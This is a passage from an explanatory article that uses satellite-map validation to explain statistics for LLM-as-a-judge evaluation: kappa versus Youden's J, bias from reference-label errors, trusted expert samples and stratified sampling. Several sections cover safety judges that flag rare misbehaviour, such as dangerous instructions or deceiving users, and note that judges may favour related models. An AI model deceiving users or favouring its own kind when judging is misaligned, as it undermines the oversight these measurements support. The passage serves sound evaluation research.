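In Guyana, Suriname and French Guiana, the two maps differ by less than one tonne per hectare, but both are about 28% below the plot measurements. Comparing the maps only with each other would have placed this region among the most reliable. In the south-west, the maps are also close to each other, but both are too high. For Amazonia as a whole, Baccini's map matches the plots almost exactly because its errors in different regions cancel out.

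Mitchard and colleagues explain the gap by regional differences in trees that neither map allowed for. The laser measures mainly canopy height, but a tree's mass also depends on the thickness of its trunk and the density of its wood. Wood density rises from west to east across the Amazon, and the relation between height and thickness also varies by region. To test this explanation, the team recalculated the plots' biomass as if wood density and the height relation were the same everywhere. The estimates fell by 17% in the north-east and rose by 12.5% in the south-west. Both changes were in the right direction but too small to account for the whole gap.

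Saatchi, Baccini and others rejected the critique in *Seeing the forest beyond the trees* (Saatchi, Mascaro and colleagues, 2014). They argued that it ignored the large uncertainty of biomass estimates on the ground, and that the plots were too few and unevenly placed. They considered the trends erroneous, the patterns artificial, and the critique invalid.

This objection is partly right. The plot team could not use its preferred interpolation method because neighbouring plots varied too much, so it used a simpler distance-weighted average. The regional figures in the last column are therefore less certain than they look. But the team also compared the maps directly with the plots, in 107 squares of 20 by 20 kilometres, and found the same trend from south-west to north-east. Interpolation cannot explain this trend, though badly placed plots still could.

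Later work makes regional errors of this kind more plausible. *A comprehensive framework for assessing the accuracy and uncertainty* (2022) checked four global biomass maps against field plots, allowed for the plots' own errors, and still found strong regional biases. It doesn't settle who was right about the Guianas in 2014, which depends on the quality of the ground data, not on the agreement between the two satellite maps.

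Models from different developers make many of the same mistakes, so a panel of AI judges will sometimes agree unanimously on the wrong mark, as in the Guiana Shield example.

### When a judge agrees with itself

Some evaluators report how well a judge agrees with itself, which is weaker evidence than agreement between models. They run the judge several times on the same answers and count how often the verdict stays the same. This check can reveal a judge whose verdicts vary too randomly to be useful, but a judge can give the same wrong verdict every time.

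Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured both the repeatability and the bias of 21 judges from nine providers, using about 541,000 judgments. The judges compared pairs of answers from three test sets. MT-Bench contains human preferences between chatbot answers and allows ties. In JudgeBench, one answer in each pair is objectively correct. RewardBench pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one.

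To measure position bias, the researchers showed each MT-Bench pair in both orders. A judge without position bias picks the first answer half the time. Qwen 3 8B, a small open-weight model, was the most repeatable judge in the study, scoring 0.992 out of 1, but the rate at which it picked the first answer was 19 percentage points away from half. On JudgeBench, swapping the two answers changed its verdict on 37% of the pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and a position bias of 12.5 points.

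Of the 16 judges tested for both properties, only these two combined very high repeatability with a position bias above 10 points. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.958 for repeatability with almost no position bias, so an evaluator cannot tell from repeatability alone whether a judge has a position bias. The researchers suppressed or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, so judges that reason at length may behave differently.

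Judges that agreed well with people on one test set didn't always do so on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench.

The study's most prominent finding is that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges discriminate. On MT-Bench, the judges matched the human verdict on 79 to 85% of pairs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.38 to 0.51, and was 33 to 41 points below the raw figure for every judge. Norman and colleagues therefore want kappa to be the headline number.

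Chance doesn't seem to explain most of that gap. If three verdicts (first answer, second answer, tie) were equally common, two raters would agree by chance a third of the time. Correcting 85% agreement for that gives a kappa of about 0.78, but the paper reports about 0.48. This is probably because the raw percentage leaves out pairs that people called ties, while kappa appears to include them. Judges that handle ties badly would then lose many points on kappa and none on the raw percentage. On RewardBench, which has no human ties, the average gap was only about 10 points. Judges do look worse on kappa, but the gap of 33 to 41 points doesn't measure how much of their agreement was due to chance.

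### Kappa, balanced accuracy and J

The land-cover protocol advises against using kappa. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) do too, in *Balanced Accuracy*, a paper mainly from Meta on choosing AI judges. They prefer Youden's J or balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The two measures give the same information on different scales.

A small example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose clinicians mark 200 of the medical answers, and the judge marks the same ones.

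| | Clinicians: right | Clinicians: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 162 | 6 | 168 |
| Judge rejects | 18 | 14 | 32 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

Raw agreement is (162 + 14) / 200, or 0.88, which is lower than the 0.90 that a judge would score by passing everything.

Kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

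Chance agreement is how often the clinicians and the judge would agree if each kept their own pass rate but chose which answers to pass at random. The clinicians pass 90% of the answers and the judge passes 84%, so by chance they would both pass an answer 75.6% of the time and both reject it 1.6% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.772. With observed agreement of 0.88, kappa is (0.88 − 0.772) / (1 − 0.772), or about 0.47.

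Sensitivity is 162 / 180 = 0.90 and specificity is 14 / 20 = 0.70, so balanced accuracy is 0.80 and J is 0.90 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.60.

The same judge might then grade a harder set, with 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If it recognises each kind as well as before, it passes 90 of the right answers and rejects 70 of the wrong ones.

| Measure | 180 right, 20 wrong | 100 right, 100 wrong | Question it answers |
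|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.88 | 0.80 | How often does the judge match the clinicians on a set like this? |
| Kappa | 0.47 | 0.60 | How far does the agreement exceed what luck would give at these pass rates? |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | How often is the judge right, if right and wrong answers count equally? |
| J | 0.60 | 0.60 | How much of a true difference between two systems shows up in the judge's scores? |

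The judge has not changed, but its raw agreement fell and its kappa rose. Collot and colleagues' first objection to kappa is that it measures how consistently two raters label the answers, whereas the aim in choosing a judge is accuracy against the truth. They also object that kappa depends on the mix of answers, as the table shows, so the sample can make a judge look better or worse. Norman and colleagues found the extreme case in RewardBench, whose standard setup puts the preferred answer first in every pair. Kappa is then exactly zero for every judge, however good, so they had to shuffle the positions to get a usable figure. J would not have helped, because it cannot be calculated without some pairs in which the preferred answer comes second.

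The land-cover protocol calls kappa's correction for chance unnecessary, and Collot and colleagues say the same for cases where the truth is known. The protocol adds that kappa contributes little because it is so closely correlated with overall accuracy. Leaving out the correction makes sense for someone using a map, since a pixel that the classifier labelled correctly by luck is still correct. Kappa suits cases where neither set of labels is the truth, such as when two physicians mark the same answers and the aim is to find out whether they apply the same standard.

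J is the natural choice for comparing systems. If one system gets 70% of answers right and another gets 80%, a judge with a J of 0.60 will show a difference of 6 points instead of 10. This assumes the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for both systems, which is false if the judge favours a model related to it.

Collot and colleagues give a real example in which the choice of measure matters. Two judges checked 1,000 responses, 83 of which were safety violations. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses. Judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. B scores higher on raw agreement (0.90 to 0.85) and on kappa (0.42 to 0.38, calculated from the published counts), but A scores higher on J (0.61 to 0.49).

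Judge A is less clearly the correct choice than the paper claims. It preserves more of the difference between two systems, but it also raises more false alarms, which add random noise to the scores. In a test of limited size, these effects nearly cancel for systems with violation rates similar to this one's, so the two judges are about equally good at detecting a small difference. A is still better if missed violations are the main worry, but a team that has to review every flagged response by hand might reasonably choose B.

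Simulations in the same paper support choosing judges by balanced accuracy as a general rule. Across 100,000 scenarios, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that best ranked five systems in 75% of cases, compared with 68% for raw accuracy and 62% for F1, another common measure. The simulated judges' sensitivities and false-alarm rates were drawn at random from 0 to 100%, so many judges were far worse than any an evaluator would consider, and the margins may differ in practice.

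The two AI papers conflict less than their recommendations suggest. Norman and colleagues studied judges that choose between two answers. Collot and colleagues wrote about judges that mark one answer at a time, and consider plain accuracy suitable for pairs. When there are two possible verdicts and each is correct equally often, kappa and J are equal, as in the second column of the table. The choice between them matters when one verdict is correct much more often than the other, which is common when a system gets most answers right or when violations are rare.

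For the medical evaluation, the evaluator should use J to choose a judge, but J is reliable only when calculated from enough wrong answers. With only 20 wrong answers, the judge's true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 48 to 85%. The evaluator should also publish the four counts, as the land-cover protocol recommends for maps, so that readers can calculate any of these measures. Readers can already do this for MedGemma from the counts in *AMNESIA*.

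## How errors in reference labels distort a score

A system's true quality and the judge's sensitivity and specificity determine the score the judge gives it. A short formula relates these quantities and shows when the score will be too high or too low, and by how much.

### The observed pass rate

Let θ (theta) be the true accuracy, meaning the share of answers that are really right. Let q1 be the judge's sensitivity and q0 its specificity. The judge passes two kinds of answer:

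1. Right answers that it recognises. These make up θ × q1 of all the answers.
2. Wrong answers that it fails to reject. A share 1 − θ of the answers is wrong, and the judge lets through 1 − q0 of those, which makes (1 − θ)(1 − q0) of the total.

The observed pass rate, p, is the sum of the two:

p = θq1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

Suppose clinicians would accept 1,200 of a system's 2,000 medical answers, so that θ is 0.60, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, as in the earlier example. The judge passes 1,080 of the right answers and 240 of the 800 wrong ones, so the score is 66%, six points too high. If a better system gets 1,800 answers right, the same judge passes 1,620 of those and 60 of the 200 wrong ones, for a score of 84%, six points below the true 90%.

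Lee and colleagues derive the true accuracy at which the bias changes sign:

(1 − q0) / ((1 − q0) + (1 − q1))

For this judge it is 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%. Below that level, the judge passes more wrong answers than it fails right ones, so the score is too high. Above it, the score is too low. At exactly 75% the two kinds of error cancel out, so the score is correct even though the judge has marked 15% of the answers wrongly.

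Judges that give grades rather than a pass or a fail can distort results in a similar way. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that tended to avoid extreme grades on a six-point scale for conference papers. Of 1,000 papers, 250 deserved a "weak accept" but about 312 received one, and 200 deserved an "accept" but about 157 received one.

### Why shared errors raise the score

The formula gives the right answer only if q1 and q0 are the judge's rates for the system under test. These rates can differ greatly between systems, even when the reference labels stay the same.

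Suppose a system answers 90% of the yes/no questions on a test correctly, and the answer key is right on 95%. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the questions and both are wrong on 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%. When both are wrong on a yes/no question, they give the same answer, so that 0.5% is also scored as correct. The system's measured accuracy is therefore 86%.

Now suppose all the key's errors fall on questions that the system also gets wrong. The key then marks all of the system's right answers and half of its wrong ones as correct, so the system appears 95% accurate. The key is still 95% correct, as it was with independent errors, but its sensitivity and specificity in the formula have changed. Both are 0.95 when the errors are independent. When the errors are shared, sensitivity rises to 1 and specificity falls to 0.50.

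For yes/no questions, a little algebra covers everything in between:

observed accuracy = 1 − (system's error rate) − (key's error rate) + 2 × (share of questions both get wrong)

The score is right when the system also gets wrong half of the questions that the key gets wrong. It is too low if the system shares fewer of the key's errors and too high if it shares more. If the errors were independent, a 90% accurate system would share only a tenth of the key's errors. When questions have more than two options, a shared error raises the score only if the system and the key choose the same wrong option.

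Giles Foody, a geographer at the University of Nottingham, has studied this problem for maps. In *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (2023), he simulated a classifier that was truly 80% accurate and scored it against references that were 90% accurate. It appeared 74% accurate when the errors were independent and 90% accurate when the classifier shared every error in the reference. He also tested a classifier that did no better than tossing a coin. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, which would be zero against a perfect reference, reached 0.65 against a reference that was wrong on 30% of cases and shared its errors. Some researchers recommend this coefficient as a standard measure for all subjects.

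### Rare classes on maps

Researchers also use reference labels to estimate how much land a class covers. The same formula applies, with θ as the class's true share of the land, and the estimate can be far off when the class is rare.

Tyukavina and colleagues cite Foody's 2013 example of a class that covers 0.5% of the land, with reference labels that are 80% accurate. The labels correctly mark 80% of the class, or 0.4% of the land. They also wrongly assign the class to 20% of the remaining area, or 19.9% of the land. This gives an estimate of 20.3%, more than 40 times the true area.

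The protocol describes this as an extreme case, but reference data of that quality exist. *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* (Foody, 2024) mentions a published land-cover dataset that was 82.4% accurate and that its users called a satisfying reference. In one study of the Amazon, experts who labelled the same images agreed on 92.1% of primary forest but only 48.8% of forest that had regrown after clearing. A more accurate reference reduces the problem but does not remove it. With labels that are 86% accurate, a class that covers 1% of the land appears to cover 14.7%.

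Errors in the reference labels also distort a map's measured sensitivity, which mapmakers call producer's accuracy, when a class is rare. In Foody's simulations, a classifier that truly found 85% of a class appeared to find only about 15% of it when the class was very rare and the errors were independent. Nearly all the places that the reference assigned to the rare class belonged to the common one. The classifier labelled most of these places correctly, but those correct labels were counted as errors.

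The distortion is smaller for more common classes, but an overall score can hide it. Tyukavina and colleagues report another of Foody's examples, in which the map is 90% accurate and the reference 95% accurate, as in the yes/no test. A class covering 20% of the land was estimated to cover 23%, and the map's sensitivity appeared to be 76% instead of 90%. Overall accuracy would have appeared only four points lower.

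### Rare misbehaviour in AI systems

Safety evaluations often test for rare behaviour, such as giving dangerous instructions or deceiving a user. Here θ is the true rate of misbehaviour, sensitivity is the share of misbehaviour that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it does not flag.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations contain misbehaviour, a true rate of 1%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 95 of the 100 real cases and 990 of the 9,900 harmless conversations. The reported rate is 1,085 in 10,000, or 10.9%.

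A system that never misbehaved would score 10.0% with this judge. If the developer halved the true rate to 0.5%, the reported rate would fall only to 10.4%, and readers could easily mistake a real improvement for noise. A more sensitive judge would not help, because false alarms make up nearly all of the total. To report a rate below 2%, the judge would have to correctly label about 99% of the harmless conversations as harmless. People could remove the false alarms by reading all 1,085 flagged conversations, but this would not find the five cases the judge missed.

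Collot and colleagues compared two safety judges on the same responses, 8.3% of which were violations. Judge A caught more of the violations than Judge B but also raised more false alarms. A's raw verdicts would have given a violation rate of about 20%, and B's about 12%. A company that switched from A to B could report a large drop in violations without changing its product.

### How often judges are wrong

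Most published figures for judges are agreement rates, which do not separate the two kinds of error. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Beyond Consensus*. They had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Each model then judged each item of feedback from all 14 as valid or invalid. Human experts marked all the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid, for example because it suggested a wrong fix or referred to code the student had not written.

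Most judges passed more than 96% of the good feedback but caught less than 25% of the bad. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most, at 53.5%, but passed only 83.8% of the good feedback, the lowest share of any judge. More than a quarter of the bad items were missed by all 14 judges.

A majority vote was no better at catching bad feedback, with a specificity of 19.2%. A veto, which rejected an item if any four judges called it invalid, raised specificity to 30.9% and still passed 95.5% of the good feedback. The researchers needed human labels to find that four was the best number.

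The table uses the observed-rate formula to show how these error rates change a score. It covers feedback that is 92.5% good, as in the study, and feedback from a hypothetical weaker system that is 70% good.

| Judge | Good feedback passed | Bad feedback caught | J | Score if 92.5% is good | Score if 70% is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lenient judge, typical of the study | 96% | 25% | 0.21 | 94.4% | 89.7% |
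| Veto by four of 14 judges | 95.5% | 30.9% | 0.26 | 93.5% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% | 0.37 | 81.0% | 72.6% |

For the good system, the lenient judge is only two points out, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has the highest J, is more than eleven points too low. An evaluator who chose the judge whose score came closest to the human one would therefore choose the lenient judge. That judge would then give the weaker system almost 90%. (This assumes that the error rates stay the same for a weaker system, whose mistakes might in fact be easier to spot.)

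Jain and colleagues also fitted the formula to the pass rates from all 196 pairings of a judge with a feedback-writing model. With human labels for five of the writing models, they could estimate a sixth model's share of good feedback to within about 1.2 points. With no human labels, the largest error was 15.8 points.

The study covers one task, and its judges date from 2024 to mid-2025. The judges' prompt may also have encouraged leniency, since its worked example gives the verdict "valid". But newer judges have also performed poorly on some tasks. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B marked answers to exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, which supplies the correct answers. J ranged from 0.09 to 0.67, depending on the judge, the subject and the system that wrote the answers.

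In biology, Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's, but the two judges' raw verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. Both judges were much worse at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones for Gemma 3 than for Qwen. Favouritism cannot explain the result, because the Gemma judge also marked the Gemma system down. In mathematics, the two systems' true accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, but both judges again put Gemma 3 significantly behind.

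Some of the evidence about errors by the strongest recent models is indirect. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) gave 300 conversations to four judges from different developers, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judges disagreed on 10 to 22% of the conversations, depending on the pair. If every conversation has one correct verdict, at least one judge in a pair that disagrees on 22% must be wrong on at least 11%. But most of the disagreements concerned borderline conversations, where people might also disagree.

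*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) is more positive about judges. It reviews earlier studies and concludes that, on subjective tasks, well-prompted judges agree with people at least as well as people agree with each other. This is compatible with the Singapore results, because a judge that passes 96% of good feedback and catches 25% of bad feedback agrees with the experts on about 91% of items when so few are bad.

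The human labels also affect the measured error rates. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) found in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* that pooling several people's ratings into one label can change the conclusion about how good a judge is. They recommend grouping items by how much the human raters agreed and, within each group, comparing the judge with a held-out rater.

### Why more items do not help

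Testing more items reduces the random error in the pass rate but leaves its bias unchanged. In the first example, the true accuracy was 60% and the judge's expected score was 66%. The table shows typical 95% intervals when an evaluator treats the judge's verdicts as correct.

| Number of answers | Typical 95% interval | Contains the true 60%? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 57 to 75% | Yes |
| 2,000 | 64 to 68% | No |
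| 200,000 | 65.8 to 66.2% | No |

The interval describes how much the pass rate would vary if the evaluator drew new questions and used the same judge. It does not account for the judge's errors. Lee and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations for each of 21 levels of true accuracy, using 1,000 answers and a judge with these error rates. At all but a few of these levels, the uncorrected 95% intervals almost never contained the true accuracy.

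Tyukavina and colleagues say such estimates converge "to the wrong target". Once the bias from the reference exceeds the width of the interval, they advise mapmakers to improve the labelling rather than add more points of the same quality. They cite work by Radoux and Bogaert in which 100 points with 99% accurate labels gave a better estimate of a map's accuracy than 10,000 points with 95% accurate labels.

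A calculation for yes/no labels with independent errors shows why. For a 90% accurate map, the large sample has a bias of 4 points and almost no random error. The small sample has a bias of 0.8 points and a random error of about 3.1, for a typical error of 3.2 points. But if the map is only 80% accurate, the large sample has the smaller typical error, about 3.0 points compared with 4.1, so 100 excellent labels would be too few.

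## Collecting a small trusted sample

If clinicians mark a few hundred of the 2,000 medical answers, the evaluator can find out how often the judge is wrong and in which direction. These marked answers are the trusted sample, a small set of items with the best labels the evaluator can get.

The quality of the labels usually matters more than their number. For the 90% accurate map in the previous example, 57 perfect labels would typically give a better estimate than 10,000 labels that are 95% accurate. For the 80% accurate map, it would take 178 perfect labels. Tyukavina and colleagues conclude that putting a hundred times more effort into labelling is more worthwhile than collecting a hundred times more points.

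They also advise mapmakers to reserve at least 30% of a project's total budget for validation, and to plan it before they make the map. In AI, it makes more sense to apply this rule of thumb to the cost of the evaluation than to the cost of the system, since 30% of the cost of training a large model would pay for more clinicians than an evaluation could use. A useful trusted sample can be quite cheap. If two clinicians each spend five minutes on each of 300 answers, then spend ten minutes together on each of 45 disagreements, they need 65 hours in total.

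### Fiducial reference measurements

Space agencies check a satellite against several kinds of data. Ordinary ground measurements cover many conditions but are individually less accurate, and other satellites and models cover even more. *Fiducial Reference Measurements (FRMs)* (Goryl, Fox and colleagues, 2023) gives special importance to a small number of very well-understood measurements, because they tie the other comparisons to a known standard. These fiducial reference measurements are independent of the satellite, fully characterised, traceable and suited to a whole class of sensors. They must meet eight requirements, most of which have a close counterpart in clinicians' marks.

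| Requirement | For a reference measurement | For clinicians' marks |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Documented comparisons link it to an agreed standard | Evidence that these clinicians apply the agreed marking procedure |
| Independence | It plays no part in the satellite's retrieval | The clinicians did not help to train the system or the judge |
| Uncertainty budget | An estimate for every source of error | How often clinicians disagree with each other, and with themselves on a second reading |
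| Documented protocols | Published, and followed in the field | A published marking guide with worked cases |
| Accessibility | Other researchers can get the data and check the processing | The mark for each answer, with comments |
| Representativeness | Comparable with what the satellite observes | Clinicians and judge assess the same thing |
| Adequate uncertainty | Small enough for the sensors it supports | Small enough to separate the systems under comparison |
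| Utility | Serves a class of missions | Limited, because a new system writes new answers |

The last row shows that trusted labels are harder to reuse in AI evaluation than in Earth observation. Researchers can use a well-measured forest plot to check estimates from every satellite that passes over it, as long as the measurement stays current. A clinician's mark applies to one answer, and the next system will word its answer differently. Expert-written answer keys are easier to reuse than marks on individual answers.

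Researchers were doing this before the practice had a name. In March 1998, they brought the infrared radiometers that they used to check satellite sea temperatures to Miami, calibrated each one against a standard heat source from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and compared the instruments with one another. They repeated the exercise in 2001 and 2009. Goryl and colleagues stress that a team must show that it used its instrument properly, even if the instrument came with a valid calibration certificate. Similarly, a medical licence doesn't show that a clinician marks answers correctly. To test the marking, an evaluator could have all the clinicians mark the same 30 answers before the real work starts, using answers for which a panel has already settled the correct marks.

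CEOS is testing a scheme to assess which measurements deserve the label. A reference network's team first grades its own work from basic to ideal on a matrix of criteria, such as instrument documentation, traceability and geographical coverage. A verifier checks the grades and the evidence, and the working group reviews the result. The network then receives an overall class. Class A networks meet every criterion, class B networks meet many of the key ones and should reach A soon, class C networks have clear value for validation and a path to a higher class, and class D is the entry level.

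A second round of trials, with 16 types of measurement, began in March 2026. In June, Castracane (2026) reported in *CEOS FRM assessment framework* that the trials were still in progress. Two networks, RadCalNet and LANDHYPERNET, had received class C, although RadCalNet may rise to B. According to the April minutes from CEOS (2026), the LANDHYPERNET team found some of the answer options subjective and had trouble giving one grade to sites of differing maturity. A network's grade can fall when it adds a new site.

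The Landsat 8 and 9 satellites scored "Ideal or Excellent" in every category when they were assessed as references for other satellites. The assessor and the person assigned to verify the assessment both came from the US Geological Survey, which operates the satellites. Landsat may well deserve the grades, but an outside verifier would make them more convincing. Similarly, an AI developer's own expert labels would be more convincing if someone outside the organization verified them.

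### Supersites are well measured but not typical

Supersites are heavily instrumented locations that each provide data for checking at least three kinds of satellite land product. They follow established protocols, have long-term funding, and are reasonably uniform at the scale a satellite observes. CEOS endorsed 55 in 2016 and chose 90 from 230 candidates for the 2026 update, according to its *Supersites for Satellite Land Product Validation*. It favoured sites that measure many variables and share their data, and gave extra credit for under-represented regions and vegetation types.

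The list still has large gaps in Africa, South America and Asia. It contains too many forests and too few croplands, shrublands and sparsely vegetated areas. *Update of CEOS-WGCV LPV Supersites V2* (Camacho, Sánchez-Zapero and Martínez-Sánchez, 2026) drew mainly on existing ecosystem networks. The original 2016 selection had accepted such sites even though their founders had not designed them for checking satellites. CEOS's April status report (2026) also listed limited adherence to the fiducial standard among the remaining problems.

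If a product works best over well-studied forests in Europe and the United States, its average error at the supersites will understate its global error. Supersites are useful for finding out how and why a product goes wrong, but estimating its global error requires randomly chosen locations. Similarly, a set of expert-marked questions that one hospital happened to compile can help show how and why an AI model goes wrong, but the model's error rate on that set may not hold for questions from elsewhere.

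### Matching what the expert and the judge assess

The mismatch between a forest plot and a much larger pixel affects many other ground measurements too. Writing in Eos in 2024, Fabrizio Niro and two co-authors described three ways to deal with this:

- Researchers sample repeatedly within a larger area and use a model to scale the results up to the pixel.
- They compare a point directly with a pixel, but only where the land is uniform.
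- They use drones, aircraft and high-resolution satellites to measure how much the land varies between the two scales.

GEO-TREES is a planned global reference system for forest biomass. At each site, field teams measure trees in quarter-hectare plots, scan three hectares with lasers on the ground, and scan at least 100 hectares from the air. The long-term aim is 100 core sites, 60 of them in the tropics, and 200 cheaper ones (Niro, 2025, *WGCV-55 Land Product Validation (LPV) sub-group report*).

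Differences in definition can cause a mismatch even when the location is right. Under the FAO's definition, a forest must cover at least half a hectare, or about six pixels of 30 by 30 metres. A map made with this definition will not label an isolated clump of four tree-covered pixels as forest. An interpreter who looks at just one of those pixels and sees trees will wrongly record a map error. Tyukavina and colleagues therefore want interpreters to apply the map's rules at the scale of the map's units.

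In AI evaluation, the mismatch often arises because a judge is validated on single claims but used to score whole answers. Suppose a judge checks each claim separately, passes 95% of correct claims, and fails an answer if any claim fails. If its errors are independent, it will pass only about 77% of fully correct answers that contain five claims (0.95⁵). An evaluator who validated the judge on single claims would overestimate its sensitivity on whole answers.

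The clinicians and the judge can also apply different criteria. If the clinicians decide whether an answer is safe to follow and the judge checks whether it matches the key, they will disagree about a harmless answer that leaves out one item in the key. They may have different information as well, for instance if the clinicians read the whole patient record and the judge is given only the last question.

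These problems are easier to fix in AI evaluation than in forest fieldwork, because the evaluator can give the clinicians and the judge the same material, unit and instructions. Restricting the sample to short answers with a single claim would also remove the unit problem, much like comparing points with pixels only on uniform land. But the results would be weak evidence about long answers, where the judge may do worse.

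### Choosing which answers to mark

For the results to hold for all 2,000 answers, the clinicians should mark a probability sample, which is easy to draw because the evaluator has a complete list of the answers. The first 200 answers, or those that users complained about, may not represent the rest, just as sites along roads may not represent the whole area of a map.

The usual formula for the size of a simple random sample is:

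n = z² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected accuracy, d is the acceptable margin either way, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For an expected accuracy of 90% and a margin of two points, Tyukavina and colleagues calculate a sample of 864. A margin of five points needs about 140. The size of the full set has little effect on the required sample size unless the sample is a large part of the set. If the evaluator cares only about these 2,000 answers, a standard correction reduces the sample from 864 to about 600. The correction does not apply if the answers represent a much larger set of possible questions.

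These numbers are for overall accuracy. Specificity depends only on the wrong answers, and if 70% of the answers are right, a random sample of 300 contains only about 90 wrong ones. A common rule of thumb in mapping is at least 50 points per class. Finding no errors in a small sample doesn't rule out a substantial error rate. By the method that Tyukavina and colleagues cite, the error rate could still be as high as 10.9% after 20 items without an error, and 2.3% after 100. An exact calculation gives higher limits of about 14% and 3%.

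### Sampling where the models disagree

Tyukavina and colleagues recommend stratified random sampling as a good general-purpose design. The evaluator divides the items into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each, taking a larger share where errors are likely or a class is rare.

The comparison of surface-water maps mentioned earlier used strata in this way. The researchers took three older maps and separated the places that all three marked as land, the places that all three marked as water, and the places where they disagreed. Agreed land covered more than 95% of the total area, so a simple random sample would have contained few points where the maps disagreed. The researchers put half of their 2,400 points in that group. Accuracy there fell from at least 98% to between 74 and 89%, and the weakest map, which found 62% of the water overall, found only 23%.

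The same design works with two AI judges. Suppose a second judge marks all 2,000 medical answers, and clinicians then mark 100 answers from each group.

| Verdicts of the two judges | Answers | Marked by clinicians | Right, according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 1,240 | 100 | 90 |
| Both fail | 460 | 100 | 20 |
| They disagree | 300 | 100 | 55 |

The clinicians accepted 165 of the 300 answers they marked, or 55%, but this underestimates the system's accuracy because the sample contains far too many disputed answers. Weighting each group by its true size gives about 69%. The evaluator has to record the groups and their sizes when drawing the sample, because the weights depend on them.

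Some teams send only the disputed answers to experts. In this example, that would miss many of the judges' errors. The judges agreed in passing about 124 wrong answers and failing about 92 right ones, so they share about 216 errors.

The estimate of overall accuracy is most precise when the number of answers sampled from each group is proportional to N × √(p(1 − p)), where N is the size of the group and p is the share of right answers in it. With 300 answers to mark, this gives about 158 where both judges pass, 78 where both fail and 64 where they disagree. Disputed answers have the highest chance of selection, about one in five. The standard error is about 2.0 points, compared with 2.2 when 100 answers come from each group. A simple random sample would need about 520 answers to reach the same standard error of 2.0 points.

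The evaluator does not know p in advance, so Tyukavina and colleagues suggest first marking a pilot sample of about 50 items per group. The best allocation also depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. In the water study, moving half of the points to agreed land would have reduced the standard error of the estimated water area by 22% but increased the standard error of the comparison between maps by 40%.

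Finding rare cases that the judge misses takes the most labels. In a worked example on forest loss in Nepal, Tyukavina and colleagues start with 100 points in each of six strata. In the stratum mapped as loss, 85 of the points had lost forest. In the stratum mapped as stable non-forest, only one point had lost forest, but this stratum covers 46% of the country. The final plan therefore has 571 points there and adds none to the stratum mapped as loss.

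The safety judge in the earlier example flagged 1,085 of 10,000 conversations and missed five cases of misbehaviour among the other 8,915. A random sample of 500 unflagged conversations would probably contain none of the five. That result would still be compatible with a miss rate of up to 0.6%, or about 53 missed cases. This limit is useful but much less precise than the count of confirmed cases among the flagged conversations.

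### Prompts have no map

Sampling the 2,000 answers shows how well the judge marked this test, but it doesn't show whether the test represents the questions people will ask the system, which is harder to establish. Mapmakers can list every pixel in a country or draw random points within its borders. Statisticians call such a list or boundary a sampling frame. No list exists of all the prompts users might write, and next year's prompts may be different.

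Logs of past use are the closest substitute. A developer can randomly sample last month's conversations, but only those its privacy rules allow it to read, and the results hold only for last month's users. Tyukavina and colleagues say that when some areas of a map have no chance of selection, the estimates apply only to the remaining area. An AI evaluation should limit its claims in the same way, for example to "English-language medical questions from consenting users in May".

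Prompts also lack a natural weight, whereas pixels can be weighted by area. The evaluator has to decide whether to count each conversation or each user equally, or to give more weight to questions where a mistake could do harm. Counting each conversation equally lets heavy users dominate the result. A system can be better under one weighting and worse under another, so the report should state which one it uses.

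### Blind, independent and agreed labels

Experts who interpret satellite images often disagree. Tyukavina and colleagues review one study in which interpreters disagreed on about 30% of cases and another in which they disagreed on up to about 40%. In a third study, interpreters agreed on 88% of cases overall, but agreement was 94% for water and only 46% for disturbed land.

The first safeguard is to have at least two experts mark each item without seeing each other's marks or the judge's. In an AI evaluation, they should not see the name of the system either. The evaluator can then settle disagreements by majority vote or discussion.

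Voting works well if the experts' errors are independent. Three clinicians who are each right 90% of the time produce a correct majority 97% of the time. Suppose the budget covers 300 individual marks and the system is 90% accurate. If one clinician marks each of 300 answers, the accuracy estimate will typically be about eight points off, nearly all of it bias. If three clinicians mark each of 100 answers, the typical error is about four points. But voting does not help if all three learned the same outdated dose. Tyukavina and colleagues cite work showing that the bias of a majority label grows when interpreters are fewer, less accurate or more likely to make the same mistakes.

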